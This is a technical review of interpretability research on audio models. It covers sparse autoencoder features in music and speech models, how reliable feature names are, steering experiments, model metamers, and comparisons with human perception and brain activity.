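Someone searching a music library might want tracks like a favourite one but with more piano. In *Steering Dense Music Retrieval with Open-Vocabulary Concept Discovery*, Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2026) try to meet such requests by adjusting SAE features. They train SAEs with 4,096 features on the outputs of models that, like CLAP, place text and audio in the same space. Each output is a vector of 512 numbers describing ten seconds of music. It is difficult to decide which features stand for "piano".

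A common shortcut for matching a feature to a word is to choose the feature whose direction is closest to the word's vector. Guinot and colleagues compared the vectors for about 300 tags with every feature's direction and usually found several unusually close features rather than a single match. The features closest to a word were also often inactive in recordings with that tag. Classifiers that used only these features scored about 0.5 out of a perfect 1, little better than guessing.

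The researchers instead looked for a small group of features that together rebuild the word's vector, while keeping the result close to the vectors of real recordings. Classifiers using these groups scored about 0.65 to 0.8. Strengthening or weakening the groups also made the search results gain or lose the requested quality, with fewer unwanted changes.

So the text side of such a model is a poor guide to which audio features represent a concept. The results also suggest that concepts are spread over several features, but the comparison used groups of the same size for both methods, so it doesn't show whether one well-chosen audio feature would have been enough.

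### Pitch, loudness and brightness in codec latents

EnCodec is a difficult case for SAEs. Aparin and colleagues left it out of their study because it was not sparse enough, but they published no numbers. Results from Paek and colleagues suggest why it is difficult. Even their sparsest SAE for EnCodec had about 820 features active at once, more than six times the number of values in the original latent. The SAEs for WavTokenizer were far sparser.

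Paek and colleagues used linear probes on all the SAE features together to predict measured properties of about 31 hours of singing, chorales, drums, guitar and piano. They did not try to name individual features. The probes predicted pitch much better than brightness. Their accuracy for loudness depended more on the codec. With loudness divided into 20 levels, accuracy was 56% to 63% for EnCodec and 17% to 49% for WavTokenizer and the encoder that DiffRhythm uses.

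EnCodec's features are the least sparse, but loudness is easiest to read from them, possibly because it affects many features at once, which would suit a probe that adds them all up. The study didn't run matching probes on the original latents, so it can't show whether the SAEs made any of these properties easier to read.

The probes can also be used to edit sound. To move a recording towards the note C5, Paek and colleagues added the probe's weights for C5 to the recording's SAE features and decoded the result. In spectrograms of a chorale, stronger edits changed the chosen property and left the others mostly unchanged. Because each edit changes many features, this is evidence for a direction that controls pitch, not for a single pitch feature.

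Paek and colleagues then applied the probes to DiffRhythm, which turns random noise into music over 32 steps. On average over 500 prompts, pitch settled first, at around step 21, followed by brightness and then loudness. But the SAEs and probes were trained on the latents of finished recordings, so they may be less reliable on the half-formed latents of the early steps.

### Accent in four codecs

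In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how well SAE features preserve information about accent. They averaged each recording's latents into one vector and trained a classifier to distinguish American from British speakers. They then trained SAEs with 16 combinations of size and sparsity, repeated the classification with the SAE features, and treated a small loss of accuracy as a sign that the codec is interpretable.

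They also trained one classifier only on which features were active, and another only on how strong the activations were, sorted from highest to lowest, with no record of which features they belonged to. The table gives the results for one of the sparsest settings, in which the SAE has ten times as many features as the codec has dimensions. Scores are F1, averaged over the two accents. Always guessing "American" would score about 41%.

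| Codec | Active features | Original latents | All SAE information | Which features | Strengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec (6 kbps) | 7 | 80.2% | 59.8% | 41.3% | 54.6% |
| DAC | 52 | 79.7% | 76.4% | 69.9% | 75.0% |
| Mimi | 26 | 88.8% | 81.1% | 80.2% | 64.1% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 52 | 92.4% | 86.6% | 85.7% | 68.8% |

DAC lost the least accuracy in 13 of the 16 settings. When the task was to distinguish American accents from those outside North America and the British Isles, SpeechTokenizer did best in 14 of 16. Wang and colleagues conclude that these two codecs are the most interpretable for accent.

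However, the comparison favours codecs with large latents, because the number of active features was a fixed percentage of the latent's size. In this setting, EnCodec had only 7 active features, while DAC and SpeechTokenizer had 52. The researchers acknowledge that this may have put EnCodec at a disadvantage. It could also explain part of Mimi's lower ranking. Testing all four codecs with the same number of active features would show how much of the difference remains.

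Comparing versions of EnCodec avoids this problem, because their latents are the same size. At the lowest bitrate, 1.5 kilobits per second, the sparsest SAEs lost 7 to 10 points of accuracy. At 6 and 12 kilobits per second they lost 16 to 23 points, although accuracy on the original latents was about the same at all three bitrates. The latents of a codec that encodes speech with fewer table entries may therefore be easier to split into features, at least for accent.

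The codecs also differ in where the accent information lies. For SpeechTokenizer and Mimi, a classifier given only which features are active does almost as well as one given the full activations. Both codecs learned partly by imitating self-supervised speech models, so their features may reflect how people pronounce particular sounds. For DAC, a classifier does almost as well with only the sorted activation strengths, which don't show which features they belong to. This is a strange way to represent an accent. The recordings come from 11 collections, so differences in recording conditions between American and British speakers might explain part of DAC's score.

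The classifiers could combine many features, so neither a high score nor a small loss shows that any single feature represents an accent. Changing selected features and listening for a different accent is a more direct test.

### Changing a speaker's age, gender and accent

In a follow-up with the same main title, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) edited SAE features and used automatic classifiers to measure the effect on the rebuilt speech. They added a fifth codec, the tokeniser from the speech generator Qwen3-TTS, and trained the SAEs on individual frames. For each pair of groups, such as women and men, they chose 30 features per group that were relatively more active for that group. To make a woman's voice sound male, they set the "female" features to a negative value and the "male" ones to a positive value, wherever those features were already active.

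Gender gave the clearest results. Editing women's voices reduced the estimated probability of a female speaker to nearly zero in all five codecs. Editing men's voices raised it to nearly 1 in Mimi, SpeechTokenizer and the Qwen tokeniser, but raised it less in EnCodec and DAC.

Estimated age was easier to lower than to raise. The edits lowered the classifier's age estimates for older speakers with every codec. They raised the estimates for young speakers mainly with SpeechTokenizer, where the average reached 52. With EnCodec, young speakers' estimates never rose above the original. The edits changed accents in both directions between American and British speech, but stronger edits did not always have larger effects. Changing South Asian English to American English worked better than the reverse.

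Some of these changes may be side effects of damaging the speech. At the lowest strength, zero, the edit switches off all 60 chosen features, whatever the intended direction. With most codecs, this alone made older speakers sound much younger, so the result doesn't show that the "young" features make a voice younger. The gender results are more convincing because opposite edits produced opposite extremes with several codecs.

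As a control, Wang and colleagues edited randomly chosen features in Mimi, and these edits had smaller effects on all three traits. But the method changes only features that are already active, so this control may be weak for the same reason as the random neurons in M2D.

Steering also generally made the words harder for a speech recogniser to transcribe and lowered the predicted sound quality. Mimi and SpeechTokenizer preserved the speech relatively well in several tests, though sometimes the voice also changed less. The chosen features evidently affect gender, and perhaps age and accent, but they also carry other information about the speech.

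## How reliable are the meanings assigned to audio features?

The names researchers give audio features usually describe the few clips that activate a feature most, but they are much less reliable for predicting when the feature will be active. In the strictest audio test so far, 92 of 500 features from a speech generator had names that passed three automatic checks. Researchers studying text models have found that features from untrained networks can score about as well on such checks as features from trained ones. Few audio studies have made this comparison.

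### How a feature gets a name

Researchers usually name a feature by starting with the clips that activate it most. Reid listened to such clips to name Whisper's neurons, and *AND* automated the process using captions. But a caption can only be as specific as the captioner can make it, so a feature for the sound "ba" was described as a man speaking.

A researcher with labelled recordings can instead search for the feature that best separates clips with a given label from the rest. Once a feature has been named, listeners can also judge the name, as they did for MusicGen's features.

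The basic test of a feature's name is whether it predicts the feature's activation on new clips. Ablation and steering instead test how the feature affects the model's output. A feature might respond reliably to laughter without affecting whether the model produces it.

### A "dog bark" feature

Suppose a feature has an activation of about 8 for a dog's bark and about 1.5 for any other sound that starts sharply, such as a clap, a slammed door or a dropped pan. A collection of 100,000 clips includes 500 with barks and 5,000 with other sounds that start sharply.

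Barks make up only 9% of the clips that activate this feature (500 of 5,500) and supply about a third of its total activation (500 × 8 = 4,000, against 5,000 × 1.5 = 7,500 for the other sounds). But the 500 strongest clips are all barks, so anyone who listens only to the top ten, or even the top hundred, will call it a "dog bark" feature.

Whether the name passes a test depends on how the researcher picks the clips. In a common test, a judge uses the name to sort a mix of ten active and ten inactive clips. If the active clips all activate the feature strongly, a judge using "dog bark" sorts all 20 correctly. If they are a random sample of active clips, only about one is a bark, so the judge gets that one and the ten inactive clips right, and 11 out of 20 is barely better than guessing. With "sharp onset", the judge would sort all 20 correctly either way, although that name doesn't reflect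 that barks activate the feature five times as strongly.

The weak activations may not matter if later layers don't use them. A researcher could test this by setting only the activations below, say, 4 to zero and checking whether the model handles claps and slammed doors differently.

### Naming features in an audio-language model

Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, automated the whole process for Qwen2-Audio, a model that takes in sound and answers in text. They trained top-k SAEs on its residual stream, using about 118,000 clips, and then chose clips to represent each feature with this score:

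representativeness = mean activation × coverage

Mean activation is the feature's average activation over all of a clip's tokens, and coverage is the share of those tokens in which the feature is active. The researchers included coverage because one audio token is often too short to contain a whole sound, so a brief peak is weak evidence of what the clip contains.

The score favours sustained sounds, so the pipeline could mislabel a feature like the one for barks. In a clip of 100 tokens, a single bark might give an activation of 8 for five tokens. The mean is 0.4 and the coverage 0.05, so the score is 0.02. Long applause might give an activation of 1.5 for 60 tokens, which makes the mean 0.9, the coverage 0.6 and the score 0.54. The pipeline would name the feature after applause, even though barks activate it far more strongly.

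To find features with a consistent meaning, Faisal and colleagues took the four clips with the highest representativeness and the four with the lowest. They used CLAP to turn each clip into a vector and averaged the similarity between pairs within each group:

monosemanticity = (similarity of top clips − similarity of bottom clips) / pooled standard deviation

A high score means that the top clips resemble one another and the bottom clips don't. A sparse feature is inactive in many clips, so the bottom four may be an arbitrary choice among clips with zero activation. The score also excludes every clip between the two extremes, where a feature's weaker responses would appear.

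The pipeline kept the 5,000 highest-scoring features. One model captioned each feature's top four clips, and another summarised what the captions had in common. The researchers then compared the resulting names with the labels in FSD50K, a collection of everyday sounds, and counted a match if their CLAP similarity was high enough. The table shows the effect of different ways of choosing the clips.

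| How the clips were chosen | Highest monosemanticity | F1 against labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, no SAE | 1.14 | 0.08 |
| SAE, random clips | 2.13 | 0.15 |
| SAE, mean activation only | 4.76 | 0.42 |
| SAE, coverage only | 5.28 | 0.45 |
| SAE, mean activation × coverage | 9.33 | 0.60 |

The SAE rows differ in how the clips were chosen, so their monosemanticity scores depend on that choice as well as on the features. Each score is also for the single best feature, and the SAE had eight times as many candidates as the raw activations. The paper reports better results in deeper layers, but two of its tables give inconsistent scores. Layer 5 has a monosemanticity of 9.17 in one and at most 7.06 in the other.

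Experts listened to the representative clips for 50 randomly chosen concepts, wrote their own descriptions and rated the automatic names from 0 to 5. The automatic names averaged 4.29, compared with 2.13 for names based on raw activations. This is good evidence that the names fit the clips. But the experts heard the same kind of top-ranked clips as the captioner, so their ratings don't show whether the names fit other audio that activates each feature.

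In the steering test, Faisal and colleagues changed features linked to emotion or gender and counted how often the model's answer switched to the intended one. The answer switched from neutral to happy in 75% of cases, from sad to happy in 68%, from happy to angry in 47% and from female to male in 61%. Steering with raw activations succeeded in only 4% to 13% of cases. The experiment had no control that steered unrelated SAE features, and it didn't measure whether the model's other answers changed. A feature that only made the word "happy" more likely would also have passed this test.

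### Do the names predict new clips?

*Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* has a stricter test, which it applies to Qwen3-TTS, a model that imitates a voice from a short sample. Gemini listened to five clips that strongly activated a feature and five that didn't activate it, then named the property that best separated them. A name had to pass three checks:

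- **Coherence:** Gemini had to find the one inactive clip hidden among ten active ones, in at least three of five trials.
- **Label fit:** using only the name, Gemini had to sort ten active and ten inactive new clips with at least 75% accuracy.
- **Label stability:** Gemini named the feature again, once from the same clips and once from new ones, and the new names had to overlap enough with the original.

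The researchers ran these checks on 500 SAE features, 500 random directions and 500 principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most.

| Directions | Coherence | Label fit | Label stability | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 92 |
| Random directions | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 17 |
| Principal components | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 1 |
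| Guessing | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.38 | – |

The SAE features did best on every check. Swapping in names from other features reduced label fit to 0.50, so the names carry information about their own features. But random directions had almost the same label fit as SAE features. The clips furthest along an arbitrary direction can easily have something in common, such as a type of voice, and a name describing it will fit fairly well. Coherence separated SAE features from random directions much more clearly than label fit did.

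Human listeners also tried to match names to clips for 50 SAE features that had passed the automatic checks and 50 that had failed. They were right 64.4% of the time for features that had passed and 51.0% for those that had failed, where guessing would give 50%. The checks therefore do select better names, but even those names helped listeners only modestly.

Most of the names that passed describe voices. Of the first 92, 72 were for groups of similar speakers, such as male narrators, and the others included accents, laughter and whispering. Testing the layer's remaining features raised the total to 684. Features that respond to only a few kinds of voice made up 19.5% of those eligible for testing but 63.7% of those that passed. The model may use much of its capacity for voices because it is designed to copy them. The researchers point out that Gemini may also be better at recognising and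 describing voices than other properties, in which case the checks would reject some features that are just as consistent.

These checks would probably miss the problem with the "dog bark" feature. A clip counted as active only if the feature's activation was more than two standard deviations above its average when active, which excludes weak responses. Koriagin and colleagues tested their names for CosyVoice3's features on weaker examples than the ones used to write the names, but the test examples still came from each feature's 20 strongest activations. On that test, names for features that respond to both text and speech scored only 0.56, where guessing would score 0.5.

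### Responding to a sound and controlling it

The Qwen3-TTS study also compared how well features predict a property with how well they control it. For each of 55 measured properties, the researchers found the two features that best predicted it, then steered with them. Steering with SAE features worked well for loudness, pitch and background noise, but mostly had little effect on accent or emotion.

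How well SAE features predicted a property was a poor guide to how well they controlled it. At layer 19, two features predicted the length of a recording well, but steering with them barely changed it. At layer 26, two features predicted the spectrum's centre of mass poorly, but steering raised it. Steering with random directions had almost no effect, even though large sets of them predicted many properties well. Steering is therefore a useful addition to label fit, which hardly distinguished random directions from SAE features.

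Steering can also fail in ways that measuring only the target property would miss. In Higgs TTS 3, another speech generator, steering with SAE features severely damaged the speech. In the tests on Qwen3-TTS and the related tests on Fish models, a supervised method had the smallest side effects. It steers along the difference between average activations with and without the property. Someone who already has labels for a property may therefore not need an SAE to control it.

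### Accurate maps that are hard to interpret

Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, looked for interpretable features in seven frozen audio encoders. They used SAEs, which rebuild a layer's activations from sparse features, and transcoders, which use sparse features to predict the next layer's activations. The best transcoder explained 99.8% of the variance in the next layer.

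The small Whisper model had no "class-monosemantic routing", which seems to mean that no route between its layers carried evidence for just one class of sound. A transcoder can still be accurate without such routes. For example, it could predict a layer's output for a cough by adding up many features that each also respond to several other sounds.

Across all pairs of layers, the correlation between explained variance and monosemanticity was only 0.123, so differences in one account for about 1.5% of the variation in the other (0.123² ≈ 0.015). The correlation would also be low if nearly all the transcoders were very accurate, because explained variance would then hardly vary. Still, this result gives little reason to treat accurate reconstruction as a sign of interpretable features.

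One version of CLAP concentrated the evidence for a label in about eight SAE features on average, while the speech encoders spread it over larger and more polysemantic sets. CLAP learns to match sounds with written descriptions, which may encourage it to organise sounds much as the labels do. However, a listener might not be able to name what each of those eight features represents.

A name that accurately describes a feature on clean recordings may not do so on noisy ones. When Batra and colleagues corrupted the audio, the small Whisper model's vectors kept pointing in roughly the same direction, but the sparse features that mattered for classification stopped activating. This model also had the largest drop in classification score.

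Noise can remove the evidence for a feature while barely changing the vector's direction. Suppose a vector has a value of 10 along a direction shared by most recordings and 1 along a direction for coughs. If noise removes the evidence for a cough, (10, 1) becomes (10, 0), but the cosine similarity between the two vectors is still 0.995.

### Scores for speaker features

Listening tests are slow, so some researchers want a score to replace them. Saget, Dugué and colleagues (2026), in *Functionnally-grounded evaluation of dimensional interpretability in sparse speaker representations*, compared several such scores on vectors that summarise a speaker's voice. Some need no labels, while others use known properties of the speakers. To help decide which scores to trust, the researchers also used typicality, a measure tied to the task of describing speakers.

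They recommend MI-DCI, a score for disentanglement, because it agreed with typicality. A representation is disentangled if each dimension tracks one labelled property, such as age or accent. "MI" stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Like any score that uses labels, MI-DCI ignores qualities that nobody labelled. Its agreement with typicality, which is also a computed score, doesn't show that either score agrees with listeners.

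Saget and colleagues tested three kinds of sparse autoencoder and found that orthogonality, which makes dimensions less redundant, worked about as well as sparsity for producing interpretable speaker representations. Sparsity may therefore not be the only way to make dimensions interpretable.

### Would an untrained network give the same result?

An SAE can produce features that are each active for only a limited part of the data, even from a network that has learned nothing. Yet *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (2025) gives the common argument that sparse features should be interpretable because their activity is limited in this way.

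Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on text models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then replaced the models' weights with random numbers and trained new SAEs. A language model named a sample of features from each SAE, and the researchers tested how well the names identified the text that activated those features. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more in the smaller ones.

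Random weights still preserve some structure in the input. A random network gives the word "cat" a similar vector each time it appears, so an SAE can easily find a "cat" feature. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the names did no better than guessing. They also found that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while features in random models stayed tied to one word or a few, a difference the naming scores didn't reflect. They conclude only that a good average naming score can't show that SAEs find more in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing more there.

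An untrained audio network might have neurons that respond most to certain octaves, and an SAE trained on that network might likewise find features that fit labels like "low hum" or "silence". A feature for one vowel across many speakers would be harder to explain without the network's training. Neither Faisal and colleagues nor Koriagin and colleagues report training SAEs on a randomly initialised audio model. The random directions in the Qwen3-TTS study are the nearest equivalent, but they are in a trained model, so the clips they pick out still reflect its training.

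Another kind of control keeps the trained model but restricts what the SAE can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave each feature a random starting direction and let it move only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity to that direction at or above 0.8. On a text model, these SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability (ordinary SAEs scored 0.90), 0.69 for detecting concepts (ordinary 0.72) and 0.73 for editing facts (ordinary 0.72).

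The restriction is looser than it sounds, because a direction of length 1 can combine 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of something learned (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). When the directions were fixed at their random start, the editing score fell to about 0.6, although concept detection was still comparable. So learning improves the features, even though some standard scores barely change.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Top-k recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three types, including batch top-k, recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. Aparin and colleagues and Koriagin and colleagues both used batch top-k on audio, so their SAEs may have missed many rarer features even where they reconstructed the activations well.

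### Would a plain probe do as well?

If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, they should make those concepts easier to detect, especially when labelled examples are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks with a text model in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They trained classifiers on small sets of SAE features and compared them with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations. They repeated the comparison with little training data, with unbalanced classes and with some wrong labels. Adding the SAE classifiers to the available methods gave no average improvement in any of these conditions.

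Features could also be narrower than their names. One feature for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after the text was translated into French, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Automatically generated names were also sometimes wrong for features that identified a concept accurately. A feature that identified places in Italy with a score of 0.989 was named "names of researchers and scientific authors".

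Several audio studies have compared SAE features with raw activations, and the SAE features have rarely done better. Aparin and colleagues found that they had no advantage for identifying vowels in HuBERT, and the SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained on codecs lost some information about accent. Koriagin and colleagues trained probes for laughter, emotion and accent on CosyVoice3's raw activations. The average scores were 0.998 or higher from layer 8 onward, and probes on all the SAE features together did about equally well.

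The most useful single SAE feature for laughter scored 0.93 at its best layer but only 0.70 at layer 20, where the researchers steered the model to laugh. The raw scores may be too high, because the neutral speech came from a different collection than the other examples, and a probe could have used differences in the recordings to tell them apart.

Raw coordinates can also be too weak a baseline. Faisal and colleagues compared SAE features with single coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect a single coordinate to match a concept. A direction from a probe for "happy" would have been a fairer comparison, particularly for steering.

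The way a study combines frames can also favour one method. In tests on text, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE classifiers beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the last word. When the SAE classifiers could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6% of a smaller set of tasks. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also had a suitable way to use the whole text.

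The Qwen3-TTS study has a similar mismatch, since it uses each SAE feature's highest value in a recording but averages the activations for principal components and random directions. With only two features, SAEs predicted human labels such as "whispered" better than principal components did in all six speech generators. Some or all of this advantage may come from using the maximum, because a whisper or a laugh that lasts for part of a recording is easier to detect from a maximum than from an average. Repeating the comparison with maximum values for every method would show how much of the advantage comes from the SAE.

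## Do audio networks treat as alike the sounds that people hear as alike?

Audio networks partly treat as alike the sounds that people hear as alike. Some networks' measures of similarity roughly match people's judgements of how similar natural sounds are, and speech models can predict part of the brain's response to speech. But researchers have synthesised noises that the late layers of a word recogniser treat as spoken words, although listeners can't make out the words. Most of this evidence doesn't require anyone to choose or name features. Rotating a layer's coordinates doesn't change the distances between its activation vectors or which sounds produce the same vector.

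### How to make a model metamer

A network that recognises words should ignore some differences between sounds. When two people say "about", its last layers should respond in much the same way to both, which researchers call an invariance. A network may also have invariances that people lack, and ignore differences that listeners depend on.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for these by making model metamers, synthetic sounds that produce nearly the same activations in a model as a natural recording. The method has four steps:

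1. Play a natural clip to the network and save the activations A at one layer.
2. Play white noise to the network and save the activations A′ at the same layer.
3. Calculate the relative difference, |A − A′| / |A|, and use gradient descent to adjust the noise so that the difference shrinks. Gradient descent normally adjusts a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only the sound changes.
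4. Repeat until the activations match. The researchers kept a metamer only if its match was much closer than chance and the network recognised the same word in it as in the original.

Every later layer also matches, because it computes its activations from those of the matched layer. The activations in earlier layers usually differ.

In the last step, Feather and colleagues asked listeners to identify the word they heard, not to judge whether two sounds were identical. A word recogniser may rightly ignore who is speaking, so a good metamer could be the same word in a different voice.

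### Words that sound like noise

The team tested two convolutional networks trained to recognise words. Both start with a cochleagram, a fixed frequency analysis modelled on the inner ear. Twenty listeners heard two-second clips and identified the word in the middle from a list of 793, so guessing would almost never succeed.

Metamers from late layers mostly sounded like noise, and listeners recognised far fewer words in them. The networks still recognised these metamers as accurately as the original recordings. Feather and colleagues found the same pattern in ten image networks and in several more that had learned without labels.

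The team didn't test self-supervised audio networks, so the results may not apply to models like HuBERT. Whisper also differs from a network that only has to name one word. Its late encoder layers still carry clear information about the speaker's gender, for example, so a metamer would have to preserve more of the original sound. Making metamers for Whisper and HuBERT would show whether listeners recognise them more often than metamers made for the networks already tested.

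### Invariances peculiar to one network

If recognising words required a network to ignore these differences, other word recognisers should ignore them too. Feather and colleagues tested this by playing each network's metamers to the other audio networks, which were variants of the same two designs with different training. The other networks usually failed to recognise the same metamers that people did. Across 144 combinations of network and layer, the correlation between recognition by people and recognition by other networks was at least 0.86.

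Many of the invariances therefore seem specific to one network. This difference is deeper than the mismatch between axes that Brown and colleagues found in image classifiers. A rotation could in principle align two sets of axes, but it can't change which sounds a layer treats as the same.

Individual people might also have peculiar invariances. Nobody can test this by making a metamer for a person's auditory system, because the method requires access to every activation and weight. Feather and colleagues argue that such invariances are at least avoidable, since changes to a network's training and design reduced them.

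### Making metamers easier to recognise

One of these changes was adversarial training. At each step, an algorithm finds a small change to the input that makes the network more likely to give the wrong answer, and the network learns to give the right answer despite the change. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable in four of the five versions in which the algorithm changed the waveform. Metamers were more recognisable still when the algorithm changed the cochleagram instead. Random changes of the same size didn't have this effect, and many late-layer metamers remained unrecognisable even after adversarial training.

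Reducing aliasing, which makes different frequencies look alike after downsampling, also helped. In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) changed the pooling operations that shorten the signal inside audio networks. Listeners then recognised more of the metamers, but not those from the deepest layers. This partly supports Cosme-Clifford's concern about aliasing in audio encoders, but the networks were word recognisers, so the result doesn't show that codecs lose pitch or timbre.

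A later method matches several networks at once. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, repeatedly cycled through a group of networks, adjusting an image for a few steps to match each one. With four convolutional networks, the metamers stayed recognisable even when the matched layers were 80% of the way through each network. Other networks identified about 42% of late-layer metamers on average, compared with under 20% in most earlier experiments.

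This fits the idea of peculiar invariances, because one network may respond to a difference that another ignores. But it doesn't show that any single network keeps all the information people need. The scores came from about 25 other networks rather than from human viewers. Groups of ordinary transformers produced metamers that looked unnatural and were unrecognisable. Since Whisper and HuBERT are transformers, it is uncertain whether the method would work for them.

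### What a metamer reveals about a layer

Suppose a layer receives the energy in two frequency bands and passes on only the total. A natural sound with an energy of 2 in each band and a synthetic sound with 4 in one band and none in the other both give a total of 4. No rotation, probe or sparse autoencoder applied after this layer can distinguish the two sounds, because the layer's output is the same for both.

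The same applies to a real metamer. If a late layer has discarded something people use to hear a word, no choice of basis for that layer can restore it. Researchers would have to look in an earlier layer or change the network. However, the metamer's activations match the original's only approximately, so the two sounds could still differ in a property that barely affects the activations, and a sensitive probe might detect it.

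However, the layer in this example may lose nothing that matters for ordinary recordings. If the two bands are always equally strong in natural sound, half the total gives the exact energy in each band. The layer loses information only when the bands differ in strength, and gradient descent starting from noise is likely to produce such a sound. Metamers are therefore weak evidence about how a network handles ordinary speech, although they prove that it would treat some very different sounds as speech.

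This also limits what a feature's name can mean. A late-layer feature might activate every time someone says "about" in a collection of recordings, so "about" would be a good name by the tests in the previous section. But the feature would activate just as strongly for a metamer of that word, which a listener might hear as noise.

The search method also affects how unnatural a network's invariances seem. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) used an image generator trained on natural pictures. They searched its outputs for images that changed one layer's activations as much as possible while keeping one output unit, such as the unit for "cup", about equally active. For a standard image network, 25 people recognised these images more often when the search changed a late layer than when it changed a middle layer or the image itself.

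Metamers show the opposite trend, becoming harder to recognise in later layers. The two results are compatible because a metamer must match a whole layer, while this method holds only one unit steady and favours natural-looking images. When Feather and colleagues favoured smooth images in making metamers for a standard network, people recognised more of them, but still fewer than those from an adversarially trained network. Unnatural inputs therefore explain part of the failure, at least in vision.

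### Judging natural and altered sounds

A more direct test is to ask people how similar two sounds are and compare their answers with distances between activation vectors. *Assessing the Alignment of Audio Representations with Timbre Similarity Ratings* (Tian, Lattner and Saitis, 2025) used 2,614 ratings of pairs drawn from 334 instrument sounds. The ratings came from 21 datasets, in which the sounds had similar pitch and loudness so that listeners would concentrate on timbre. One score was how often a model agreed with people about which of two sounds was closer to a third.

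Many trained models did worse than MFCCs, a short description of a sound's spectrum computed with a fixed formula. Tian and colleagues got the best results from CLAP by taking the mean and standard deviation of each channel in several of its internal layers, rather than using its usual output vector. These statistics describe the general character of a sound without recording when each part occurs. CLAP evidently carries information about timbre that distances between its output vectors reflect less well. This measure depends on the network's coordinates, because rotating them would change the standard deviations.

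The version of EnCodec for audio sampled 24,000 times a second matched listeners' judgements more closely than the 48,000 version, which was trained only on music. Tian and colleagues suggest that stronger compression and more varied training data help a codec keep what listeners notice. The two versions differ in both respects, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

*Interpretable and Perceptually-Aligned Music Similarity with Pretrained Embeddings* (Vohra and Akama, 2026) found that, for whole pieces of music, CLAP and a similar model, MuQ-MuLan, matched listeners' judgements of similarity about as well as models trained specially for the task. Vohra and Akama improved the match further by separating the instruments and using listening tests to learn how much weight to give each one.

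In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) played altered speech to several kinds of speech recogniser and compared their errors with published results for people. In one test, they cut speech into short segments and reversed each one. People understand this speech perfectly when the segments last 5 to 50 milliseconds and partly when they last over 100, and the recognisers' accuracy varied with segment length in a similar way. Like people, the recognisers also coped better with slowed speech than with speech sped up by the same factor.

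People and the recognisers differed clearly on one alteration, which inserts short silences between segments of speech that is too fast to follow. The silences help people understand the speech, up to about the point where they restore its original length, but every recogniser got steadily worse as the silences grew longer. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that the recognisers lack some mechanism for handling time that people have. They also warn that the similar curves are ambiguous, because if the information needed to recognise a word is spread over a certain length of time, any system that uses it will fail once the segments are long enough to scramble it.

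### Predicting brain activity

Researchers also compare networks with the brain by using a network's activations to predict brain activity in people listening to sound. In *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance*, Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025) asked which information in a speech model makes these predictions possible. They used recordings from electrodes implanted in the brains of nine people with epilepsy, made while they listened to a 30-minute podcast.

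The researchers compared Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM with six sets of hand-designed features. Two described the sound itself, and the others described whether speech was present, which phonemes occurred, the grammar, and the meaning of each word. The features for meaning came from GPT-4's answers to 56 yes-or-no questions.

To measure how much two sets of features overlap, the researchers predicted the brain signal from each set alone and from both together. Suppose a spectrogram explains 10% of the variance in a signal, Whisper explains 12%, and the two together explain 13%. The shared part is 10 + 12 − 13 = 9%, so Whisper covers nine-tenths of what the spectrogram explains.

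The table gives the real results. The first column is the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity at each model's best layer. The next two show how much of the spectrogram's contribution the model covers in two brain areas that process basic properties of sound. The last column shows the share of variance in the model's activations that the spectrogram explains, at its peak and at a late layer.

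| Model | Correlation with brain activity | Spectrogram's contribution covered, highest | Spectrogram's contribution covered, later layers | Variance in activations explained by spectrogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 0.073 | 90.4% | 77.5% | 0.204 to 0.093 |
| WavLM | 0.073 | 89.5% | 80.1% | 0.192 to 0.120 |
| HuBERT | 0.069 | 96.2% | 71.9% | 0.234 to 0.055 |

The spectrogram therefore accounts for much less of the activations in later layers, but these layers keep most of the part that predicts brain activity. In Whisper, they best preserve frequencies between 100 and 1,000 Hz, a range that matters for speech.

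The speech models also carry information about meaning that the features for sound, phonemes and grammar don't account for. In part of Broca's area, a brain region involved in language, the models explained about 40% of what only the features for meaning could explain, and larger models explained more. Other work suggests that ordinary speech models capture meaning less well than they could. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025) found that further training on brain scans made wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT match late language areas better but hardly changed their match with primary auditory areas.

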